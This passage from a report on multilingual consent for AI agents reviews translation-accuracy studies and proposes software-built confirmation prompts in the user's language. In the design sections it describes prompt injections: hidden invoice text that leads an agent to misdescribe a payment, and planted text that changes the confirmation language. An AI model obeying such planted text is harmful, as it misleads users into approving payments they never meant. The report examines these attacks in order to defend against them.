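Guessing would have given a score of 50%. Every aid except the error highlights improved scores by a statistically significant amount. Back-translation added 11.3 percentage points and the table added 10.6. Ki and colleagues report these gains as 18.7% and 16.1%, relative to the unaided scores. The group with the table had the highest final score, but it also had the highest unaided score, and its final score was not significantly different from the back-translation group's. Only about 18 people used each aid.

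The highlights failed because they marked words in a language the participants could not read, and one participant complained that they did not show what those words meant. The explanations led participants to change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for the table. But participants rated the explanations as just as helpful as the other two.

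Without help, participants correctly approved 73.3% of the safe translations but caught only 50.9% of the unsafe ones, about what they would have caught by guessing. Part of this difference comes from a general tendency to approve, as they called about 61% of the translations safe although only half were.

Even with the best aid, participants would have shared nearly a third of the unsafe translations. For a payment question, missing a serious error usually does more harm than sending a good translation for review. The explanations helped people catch almost as many unsafe translations as the table did, so they did better by that standard than on their overall score.

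### Why back-translation helps in some experiments and not in others

Many people already check translations by translating them back, but earlier experiments gave conflicting results about whether this works. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write short messages, such as a request to a hotel, for translation into Czech or Estonian. They could reword their English until they were satisfied with the result. Sometimes they saw a back-translation, sometimes other aids, and sometimes no aid. Native speakers then rated the translations.

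Seeing a back-translation raised the participants' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations. Confidence was only weakly correlated with quality (0.14). Misplaced confidence would be dangerous in a permission request, because people would be more willing to say yes but no more likely to be right.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, gave 65 doctors who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate. The doctors decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. After a first round without help, 35 doctors saw back-translations. The other 30 saw a label with software's estimate of how much of the meaning the translation had kept.

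The researchers scored the doctors by rewarding confident correct decisions and penalising confident wrong ones. The quality labels raised this score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it. But back-translation was much better than the labels for catching dangerous errors. One sentence told the patient how to take two antibiotics, and bilingual doctors had judged its translation inadequate and highly risky. Of the doctors with back-translations, 94% rightly withheld it, compared with 53% of those with quality labels. For a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

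This comparison is between two aids, so it may overstate the benefit of back-translation. The software had labelled two of the nine riskiest translations as fully consistent with the original, and some doctors probably trusted those labels. Even with a back-translation, only 31% of doctors made the right decision about a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. A back-translation can mislead because translating the text back can add a new error or happen to correct the first one.

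The experiments disagree less than they seem to. Ki and colleagues cite Zouhar's experiment as one in which back-translation failed to make decisions more accurate, but its participants had to find better wording rather than accept or reject a translation. That is harder, because a back-translation may reveal a mistake without suggesting how to fix it. One participant's "I teach my son English" came out in Czech as teaching an Englishman, and changing it to "English language" fixed it. But when someone replaced "has expired" with "out of date", the Czech got worse.

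There was also less to correct in Zouhar's experiment, where native speakers rated the translations about 4.2 out of 5 on average, while about half of the translations in the other two experiments were inadequate. An average can also hide the benefit of back-translation. Mehandru and colleagues found no overall gain from it either, and saw a benefit only when they looked at the most harmful errors.

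Ki and colleagues may have found an overall gain because their errors were planted. Changing or removing a detail in an otherwise correct translation produces a clear difference when the text is translated back into English. Natural errors often come from words with two meanings, and back-translation can fail to reveal them. Back-translation may therefore be somewhat less useful in practice than the newer experiment suggests.

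### Users who see only the translation

The participants in all three experiments knew what the original said, as the sender of a message would. A user whose agent asks for permission is the recipient, and sees only the translation.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, came closer to this situation with an experiment on 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. Each of four messages appeared in Spanish with an English translation, and the visitors chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. The second and third translations contained errors, and only 36 of the visitors read Spanish well.

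Some translation errors pointed visitors to the wrong picture. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The translation used "write" instead, which suggested a wall of handwritten notes. Errors like this made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, while those who read Spanish well did no worse than usual. Visitors were about as confident with a faulty translation as with a correct one.

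The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate any kind of faulty translation significantly lower than a correct one, though the group may have been too small to show a small difference. They even missed clumsy English such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", which other English speakers had noticed when the researchers were preparing the material. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they did not know what else to do, not necessarily because they believed them.

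The same is likely to happen when an agent asks a question in Finnish and the user pastes it into a translation app. He can read the result but cannot check it against the Finnish, and he wants to get on with his task. He might be more careful than he would be in a museum game, because the stakes are higher, but he still could not tell whether the translation was accurate.

Ki and colleagues found that people judge translations poorly without help. This problem therefore applies to permission requests too, and may well be worse there, since the user cannot read the original to compare it. Back-translation does not help a Spanish reader, because it turns the question back into the English he could not read, and Ki and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not suit such readers. They think a question-and-answer table could be adapted for them, but a machine would also have to translate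 the original's answers into Spanish, and they did not test this version.

These aids should work better when the user is the sender, because he knows what the message is meant to say. For example, a man who reads only English might ask his agent to tell his landlord in Spanish that he is not leaving in June. If the translation drops the "not", a back-translation could show him the error before he approves the message. The same applies to staff who write a company's warnings in English and publish them in other languages.

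An agent's software also has both texts, so it could compare them before the user sees anything. It could use each text separately to answer the same few questions, such as how much the user will pay, to whom, and whether the payment will repeat. In the worked example, the reversed negation would produce "yes" from the English and "no" from the Spanish, and the software could hold back the question it was about to show the user. The question-and-answer tables work in roughly the same way, except that a person compares the answers. The software would still miss any mistake that the checking model also made.

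### How accurate are current translations?

The more often translations are wrong, the more these checks matter. Researchers have studied translation errors most closely in hospitals, where patients go home with short written instructions about medicines and danger signs.

Machine translation into Spanish is already very good. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, on 100 sets of instructions that doctors had written for real patients. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two medical interpreters gave the translations average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. They flagged only one translation for further review, over the Spanish term for "concussion", then decided it was acceptable.

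Results for Spanish are a poor guide to other languages, though. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 sets of instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words, roughly the length of a detailed permission request. Professional translators graded machine and human translations without knowing which was which. The table shows how many sections contained an error that could delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

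| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation used "test tube" for the feeding tube in a child's nose, whose position parents had to check before each feed. Another left out an instruction to take rescue medicine. A third used "poetry" instead of "sensation" in a warning about changes after surgery, though that error is odd enough to make a reader ask about it.

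The hospital used Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation program. Its staff had preferred this to a large language model after a very small trial, partly because they feared a language model would invent things. These results are therefore weak evidence about the best current models. They also show that professional translators make serious mistakes, so a company that pays for human translation still needs to check it.

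Language models may be safer than that hospital feared. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found five potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's. But each tool translated only four short texts into each language, far too few to show that ChatGPT-4 rarely makes such errors.

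*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 medical documents into eight languages. Models then translated the results back into English, and software measured how closely the meaning matched the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Haitian Creole scored 0.955, Tagalog 0.950 and Spanish 0.954. These scores are encouraging, especially for Haitian Creole, in which earlier tools made many more serious errors than in Spanish.

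This evidence of safety is weaker than the hospital studies because no bilingual person checked the translations for mistakes. A similarity score for a whole document would hardly change if one "not" disappeared. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 on the same test, below Claude's 0.987, perhaps because a literal translation is closer to the original wording when translated back than a natural one is. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), about a system for 1,600 languages, warns that automatic scores tend to favour literal translations and can stay high when crucial information is missing. The Tagalog translations also left 68% of the medical terms in English, which may not help a patient who knows no English.

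### Languages with less training text

Haitian Creole and Tagalog are also not typical of all lower-resource languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), people scored translations by several commercial models out of 5. For Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, the best model scored 4.46. For Fongbe, spoken mainly in Benin, the best model scored 2.20, and two other models scored about 1. A company that tested only Hausa could wrongly conclude that its translations worked for other African languages.

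Newer models translate much better than older ones. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) reports human ratings of translated scientific texts in six African languages. In Amharic, the fluency score rose from 1.3 for GPT-4o to 3.6 for GPT-5.4, and the score for accuracy errors, where lower is better, fell from 5.5 to 1.4. Luganda translations also improved, but their error score fell only from 3.7 to about 2.1. Scientific prose is harder to translate than a question about an electricity bill, so models may do better on short permission requests.

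The direction of translation also matters. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which covers models from about 2025, found that translating from English or French into African languages was notably harder for the models than the other tasks it compared. An agent that drafts its questions in English has to translate in this direction, so it may understand a user's request in Amharic but be unable to ask a reliable question back.

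There seem to be no published studies in which bilingual people checked how the leading models of late 2026 translate permission requests. The closest evidence suggests that serious errors are now uncommon in Spanish, probably becoming less common in languages such as Amharic, and still frequent in languages such as Fongbe.

An imperfect translation can still be much better than none. In the invented example of 1,000 users, 970 could not properly read a payment question in Finnish, which put £194,000 at stake. Suppose software translated the question into a language each of them reads and made a serious mistake one time in 50. About 19 users would then see a misleading question, and the amount at stake would fall to about £3,900. With an error rate like the one Martos and colleagues found in Somali, nearly all 970 would be misled.

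Those 19 users would be worse off than before in one respect, because a fluent question in their own language gives them no reason to cancel or ask for help.

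## Would repeating critical questions in the user's own language work?

A company cannot check every sentence that a machine translates for its users, but it can pay professionals to translate a few dozen important questions in advance. Before an agent takes a consequential action, an echo repeats the relevant confirmation question in the user's own language, and the system accepts an answer only to that version. The rest of the conversation can be in any mixture of languages.

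### How an echo works

A model that has followed planted instructions may describe its own action falsely, so ordinary software outside the model has to run the echo:

1. The software checks each action the agent attempts against a list of consequential ones, such as paying, deleting, sending or sharing.
2. If the action is on the list, the software holds it and looks up the language the user chose for important questions. It does not guess the language from the conversation.
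3. It takes the professionally translated template for that action and fills in the real recipient, amount or object from the action itself.
4. It asks this question alone, with no text from the agent around it.
5. It accepts only an answer that names the action, such as a button marked "Pay €240". A "yes" typed into the chat has no effect.
6. It allows only the action in the question, once, within a few minutes.
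7. It stores the question exactly as the user saw it, with its language, the answer and the action that followed.

An echo therefore needs the trusted display and the binding that Weng calls consent integrity, and adds a language the user can read.

Google already uses fixed rules to decide when Gemini must ask the user for confirmation. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation among the "deterministic" defences, which do not depend on a model's judgement. A central policy program controls these defences, and Google can respond to a new attack faster by changing the program's settings than by retraining a model.

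### Paying a €240 invoice in Portuguese

Marta runs a small delivery business in Dublin. She reads Portuguese well and English poorly, but her agent works in English because most of her emails are in English. When she set it up, she could pick the language it would use for questions about money and other important matters. Each language was listed under its own name, and she chose "Português".

A garage emails her an invoice for €240, and the agent prepares the payment. The software holds it and opens a separate screen.

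| What Marta sees | What it means |
|---|---|
| O assistente quer fazer este pagamento: | The assistant wants to make this payment: |
| Valor: 240,00 € | Amount: €240.00 |
| Para: Moreira Motors | To: Moreira Motors |
| Conta: terminada em 4821, nunca usada antes | Account: ending in 4821, never used before |
| Quando: hoje, uma só vez | When: today, once only |
| Pagar 240 € / Não pagar / Não percebo | Pay €240 / Don't pay / I don't understand |

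The template uses labelled lines because a complete sentence could become ungrammatical when the software inserts a name. In Portuguese, the form of "to the" depends on the gender of the next word, and the software may not have the gender of a company's name on record.

Marta presses "Pagar 240 €" and the payment goes through. If the agent had then tried to send €420, or €240 to a different account, the software would have blocked it and asked again. If she had pressed "Não percebo", a reply missing from the confirmation protocols described earlier, the payment would have waited while the software offered her a recorded explanation or a person to talk to. If she had pressed nothing, no money would have been sent.

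Marta cannot tell from the echo whether the invoice is genuine. If a fraudster changed the account number in the garage's email, the screen would accurately show the fraudster's account, and she probably doesn't know the garage's number by heart. The words "never used before" give her a reason to phone the garage, but she would see them for every new supplier.

### Why the model should not write the echo

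Telling the model to repeat its question in Portuguese would be easier. In ordinary use this would probably work much better than asking in English, because leading models write Portuguese well and nearly always use the right language when told which one.

The protection fails when someone has misled the model. Suppose someone hides text in the invoice instructing the agent to describe the payment as an update to Marta's contact details. The model might then ask her in perfect Portuguese whether to update them, and she would have less reason to be suspicious than if the question were in English. Software that builds the question from the pending payment would still show her the €240 payment.

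A model also words its questions differently each time, so nobody can check them all beforehand. Even when a response is mainly in the right language, parts of it can be in another. When Oh and colleagues gave five models Korean prompts containing English nouns, about 5% of responses on average included a sentence in an unrelated language, such as Japanese or Russian.

Professional translators also make serious mistakes, and an error in a template affects everyone who reads that language. A second translator should therefore check each template, and some ordinary readers should say what they think each button will do. These checks are affordable for 50 short templates but not for every sentence a model might write.

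When an unusual action has no template, a question written by the model may be the only one available. The software could use a fixed Portuguese sentence to label the question as the agent's own description, and block its use for payments or permanent deletions.

### What phones and payment systems already do

A click on "accept" is weak evidence of consent. The FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), from an industry group that develops sign-in standards, explains that it is hard to know whether the user saw the action. Proving later that they did also depends on stored logs that someone could have altered.

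Google built a stronger confirmation into some Android phones. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* gives the example of a prompt asking Ashlyn whether to send $500 to Jordan. If she agrees, the app can have the phone sign the exact text she saw, along with a number the bank issued for this one request so that nobody can reuse her approval. The app may attach other data, such as the prompt's language, but the bank must not assume that this data matches what she read.

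The bank still has to check the sentence, which could be in any of dozens of languages. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends a simple method that would also suit an echo. The bank's computer generates the sentence again with the same program as the phone and compares the two texts character by character, so it never has to interpret the Portuguese.

A signature on a sentence shows that the user saw it, but not that they understood it. The Android Open Source Project supplies translations for the fixed parts of the screen, such as the word "Cancel", but the app's developer writes the question. A user could therefore see familiar buttons under a question they cannot read, and the familiarity might encourage them to press one.

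Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation* announced the feature's retirement, citing low use by app developers and high costs for phone makers, who each had to write and maintain special screen software for a protected part of the phone. Engineers later reversed that change, calling it an "inadvertent partial deprecation", according to OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation"*. Google's documentation from February 2026 still describes the feature.

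Android's special hardware protects the prompt even if someone has taken over the phone's operating system. Repeating a question in the user's own language to guard against language gaps and misled agents doesn't need that much protection. A bank's app or the agent company's servers can do it, as long as the agent cannot change the repeated question, so it should cost much less to adopt.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties approval of a remote payment to its amount and payee. It also requires the bank to make the payer aware of both details, accept each approval code only once, and protect the displayed information from tampering. These are all parts of an echo, but the regulation doesn't specify which language the bank must use. An English screen probably doesn't make Marta "aware" of much beyond the number and the name.

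The law that will replace the current payment directive might strengthen her position. In *PSR* (2024), the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE quotes the European Parliament's proposed wording, which bases a payer's permission on "full knowledge of relevant facts including amount, recipient and purpose", and objects that this makes authorisation subjective. The objection has some merit, because a bank cannot see what its customer knows, but storing a question asked in the customer's chosen language would give both sides better evidence. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), EU governments adopted their joint position on 29 October 2026, and Parliament still has to vote on it.

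Parts of a question are easy to translate when they come from a short, fixed list. The EU's new digital identity wallet, an app for proving who you are and approving payments, has one such list. Chandran, Lundin and Padayatti (2026) explain in *Payment Authorisation in EUDI Wallets* that the wallet receives the frequency of a repeated payment as one of 14 codes. Their company's version shows "QUTR" as "Every quarter" and "TOWK" as "Every two weeks". A translator needs to prepare only 14 phrases in each language.

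Other requests, such as raising a daily limit from €1,000 to €10,000, reach the wallet as free text from the bank. Chandran and colleagues say the wallet must show this text exactly as it arrives, so a user who cannot read the bank's language still cannot read the request. Banks could instead send a code for "raise daily limit" and the two amounts, which the wallet could display in the user's language. Many banks will have to make these choices soon, since all but the smallest must accept the wallet by 24 December 2027 if a customer asks to use it.

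Web browsers offer a similar confirmation. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2022), a proposed web standard, notes that regulations may require evidence that the user saw and agreed to the payment details. When Phillips reviewed the proposal, the payee's name carried no label for its language or writing direction, so a screen reader might mispronounce it, or a browser might display an Arabic name and the digits beside it in a confusing order. Xue (2022) later closed the issue, pointing to a new field for the language of the request.

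### How other remedies compare

A company could also try to protect users without repeating the question.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Approvals of questions the user could not read | Forged invoices and careless approvals | Preparing and updating templates |
| Suspending permissions when an unexpected language appears | A sudden question in a foreign language | False questions in the user's own language | False alarms |
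| Asking the user to restate the action | Misunderstanding and inattention | Details the user copies without checking | Time and effort |
| Pictures and numbers | Wrong amounts and some wrong payees | Conditions, such as monthly renewal | Ambiguous symbols |
| Confirming on a second device | Tampering with the first screen | Questions in the wrong language | Delay, and the need for another device |
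| Allowing fewer actions | Every harmful action that is no longer possible | Harm from the actions that remain | A less useful agent |

Suspending permissions depends on software recognising the language, which is hard with short texts. "Pagar 240 €" is the same in Spanish and Portuguese. If one question in 1,000 were in an unexpected language and the software judged 99% of questions correctly, it would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 questions, only one of them genuine, and users would soon switch it off. An echo avoids this difficulty because the language comes from a setting and the answer from a fixed set of buttons.

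Asking users to restate the action gives the best evidence that they understood it, as in ordinary conversation. But if they can use their own words, software has to check whether those words match the action, and it may get this wrong. Users who only have to copy something may do so without thinking. Many of the Japanese participants in the study of web links retyped a misspelled address and still fell for the trick. Typing "240" before a payment takes little time, and a company could require it only for unusually large sums.

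Numbers are easier than words to understand in a foreign language, but they can still be misread. In Portugal "1.240 €" means one thousand two hundred and forty euros, while an English reader might take it for €1.24. A shop's logo can help a user recognise the payee, but a fraudster can copy it. Terms such as "this will renew every month unless you cancel" are also difficult to show in a picture.

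A second device lets the user check a payment on a screen that the first device does not control. *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking*, a European Banking Authority (EBA) answer to a question about EU payment rules, describes banks that text the amount, the payee's details and a code to the customer's phone. The customer is supposed to check the details before using the code. This works only if the text is in a language she reads. It also fails if her agent can read her text messages, because the agent then has the code too. Dedicated devices avoid that problem, but EBA notes that some of them accept only digits, so they cannot process a full account number that contains letters.

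Allowing fewer actions is the only one of these remedies that protects a user who understands nothing on the screen. If an agent can pay at most €100 a day, the user cannot lose €1,000 through it in an afternoon, whatever language it uses, but Marta could not use it to pay the garage. A limit works well alongside an echo because it caps the loss when the echo fails. The question of whether to raise the limit is then one of the most important to ask in the user's own language.

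### Which language should the echo use?

Designers of payment screens have disagreed about this for years. An early web standard let the browser show its payment screen in the browser's own language. Phillips (2021) objected that the shop's website might be in another language and that the mixture would be "undesirable". A sudden change of language does look like a mistake to a shopper who reads both. An echo mixes languages deliberately, putting the shopper's understanding of the payment ahead of a consistent appearance. A fixed line explaining that the user chose this language would make the change less alarming.

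The browser's language can also be wrong. A migrant may have a phone that an employer or a relative set up, or may use it in English because the manufacturer doesn't offer Tigrinya. The language a person writes in doesn't reliably indicate their circumstances either. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about taxes, benefits and similar subjects without naming a country. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English questions assumed American rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese questions assumed Chinese rules. They recommend that a system ask the user which country they mean or state which country its answer covers.

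Software that repeats critical questions in the user's own language should ask for the user's language and country separately. A Chinese speaker in Germany who wants to cancel a subscription needs her rights under German law explained in Chinese. The rules that apply in Shanghai would be wrong for her, even though she could read them.

People in a bilingual household who share a tablet or speaker can have separate profiles, but they forget to switch between them. A tablet could show the question in both of the household's languages, as the consent forms in London did with English and Bengali, though this doubles the text. Hearing each question twice from a speaker would be tedious, so the speaker could instead send the question to the phone of the person whose money is involved.

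Someone learning French may set their whole phone to French for practice but still want to read a loan agreement in their own language, so repeated questions need a separate language setting. People fluent in two languages can choose either, and many care which one they get. The native speakers who judged prompts for Oh and colleagues knew both languages at least at a basic level, yet for over 92% of the prompts they rated a reply in the wrong language as more than a trivial annoyance.

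Translation work causes no false alarms, because the agent's action triggers the echo, whatever the language of the conversation. If Marta asks for a German letter to her landlord, the echo appears only when the agent is about to send it. The echo can show her in Portuguese who will receive the letter, but she would still need a back-translation or a German speaker to check what the letter says.

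The agent must not be able to change the language setting. Otherwise, planted text could tell it to switch Marta's important questions to Finnish before it asks for money. The software should treat a change of language as a consequential action and confirm it in the old language first. A new user whose relative chose the wrong language could not read that confirmation, so the company also needs another way to reset the language, perhaps by phone with an interpreter.

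### Users who cannot read, and languages without templates

Repeating the question in writing does not help someone who cannot read any language. This might include some of the refugees in the Kansas phishing study, many of whom had little schooling. The software can read the question aloud, let the user replay it, and show the amount in large digits. The user could answer by saying "pay 240 euros" in their own language or by pressing one of two buttons that play their labels aloud when touched.

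According to Android Developers, Android's protected prompt may be unavailable while accessibility services, such as screen readers, are running. Designers have good reason to restrict these services, since a program that can read the screen and press buttons could also approve a payment. But people who need the screen read to them may then lose the best protection, so an echo should include its own recorded speech from the start.

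Many languages will have no templates, at least at first. Payment companies often use English instead. In ecommpay's *Interface language support*, for example, the payment form uses the language the shop requests if it is available, and otherwise English. This is sensible for a shop because some customers will still be able to complete the purchase. But a user who cannot read English again faces a critical question they cannot read, and nobody is notified.

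Asking users for a second language when they set up the agent would be safer. A man who reads Fongbe best may read French well enough to approve a payment, and he is a better judge of this than the software. If he reads no supported language, the agent should be able to look things up and draft messages for him but not spend his money. The exception is when a person he trusts or a professional interpreter explains each request. This is unfair, because the people with the fewest alternatives get the least capable agent. Recording a few spoken templates in Fongbe would remove most of the unfairness, and recording 50 sentences takes much less work than making a model reliable in the language.

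Machine translation could fill the remaining gaps if the company checks the results. The templates are the same for every user, so the company could have a model draft all 50 and pay one fluent speaker to correct them.

### Keeping the questions rare

An echo that appears too often will stop working. Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, although they could read every one. An echo might strengthen the habit of approving prompts, because its wording and layout are the same each time. The parts that change, such as the amount and the payee, should be much more prominent than the parts that stay the same.

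Suppose Marta's agent takes 300 actions a week, six of them payments or deletions. In the study of 80 volunteers, the typical time with the best design was 33 seconds per request. At that rate, echoes for only the payments and deletions would take her just over three minutes a week, while echoes for every action would take two and three-quarter hours. Her payments are simpler than the study's requests, so the real times would probably be shorter, but she would still not read 300 questions carefully.

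The European Commission's regulation already lets banks ask customers less often. A bank may skip the full check for a remote payment of up to €30, until such payments reach a limit on their total or number. It may also skip the check for payments to payees on a list the customer has approved, for later payments in a series of equal payments to the same payee, and for some payments that its fraud checks rate as low-risk. Creating the list or the series always requires the full check.

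An agent could follow the same pattern, asking Marta once whether to trust the garage and then paying its small invoices without asking again. But each such permission makes the first question more important. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, describes how payments by agents turn a single instruction into a continuing mandate. Marta loses €240 if she misreads a question about one payment, but she could lose €2,880 in a year if the question permits the same payment every month.

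Chandran and colleagues treat such mandates differently on the wallet's screen. It shows the business's name above the amount, a button labelled "Authorise Mandate", and a sentence on when the business may take money. If the request contains no dates, that sentence includes the words "may charge at any time", which are blunt enough to make some people stop. An echo for a standing permission should also state the most it could cost in a year and how to cancel it.

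Any list of consequential actions will always contain some errors. A short list misses harmful actions that look routine, such as forwarding an email that contains a password, while a long one produces more questions than people will read. A guard can help by blocking clearly harmful actions without asking, so that the system repeats questions in the user's language only when the user alone knows the right answer.

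### How to test an echo

None of the studies described so far tested an echo on people using an AI agent. The closest is probably the London experiment on cancer treatment, in which a bilingual consent form improved volunteers' understanding. It supports the basic idea, but those volunteers had an interpreter and were not trying to finish a task. Irshad and colleagues' browser card had the right structure for an echo, but it was tested with a fixed rule in place of a user.

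An echo changes both the language and the template, so a trial should separate their effects. Researchers could recruit people who read Portuguese, Vietnamese or Amharic well but English poorly, and randomly assign them to four groups.

| | Question in English | Question in the user's own language |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the question | Group A | Group B |
| Software fills in a template | Group C | Group D (echo) |

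A fifth group, made up of fluent English readers, would see the English template. Their results would show how many harmful requests people approve when language is not an obstacle.

Participants would spend two weeks using an agent to pay a small business's invoices from a fictional budget, and would keep part of any money left as a bonus. Mistakes would reduce the bonus, but nobody would risk their own money. Each person would receive about 40 requests, two of them harmful. In one, the agent would accurately describe a payment to the wrong company. In the other, planted text would lead the agent to describe a payment as something else. Half the participants would receive each harmful request in the first week and half in the second.

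The main result would be the share of harmful requests that people approve. With about 170 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 60% to 45% on one of the harmful requests. Five groups would need about 850 people, which is more than most of the experiments described earlier but feasible for a large company. Comparing the three languages with one another would take more people.

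The researchers would also need to count how many harmless requests people refuse and measure how long each decision takes. Native speakers should ask participants what they had agreed to only at the end, because asking after every request would keep people unusually alert. They should also score the answers themselves, because automated judges often disagreed with human ones in the government tests.

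Several results would count against the echo. If group D refused more requests of both kinds, harmful and harmless, the unfamiliar screen would only be making people nervous. If group C did almost as well as group D, clear labels and digits would be enough for simple payments, and companies could avoid paying for translation. If group B matched group D even when planted text had misled the model, the case for templates would be much weaker, though it is hard to see how users could detect a false description in fluent Portuguese. If group D's advantage disappeared in the second week, a company would have to ask the questions less often before translating them into more languages.
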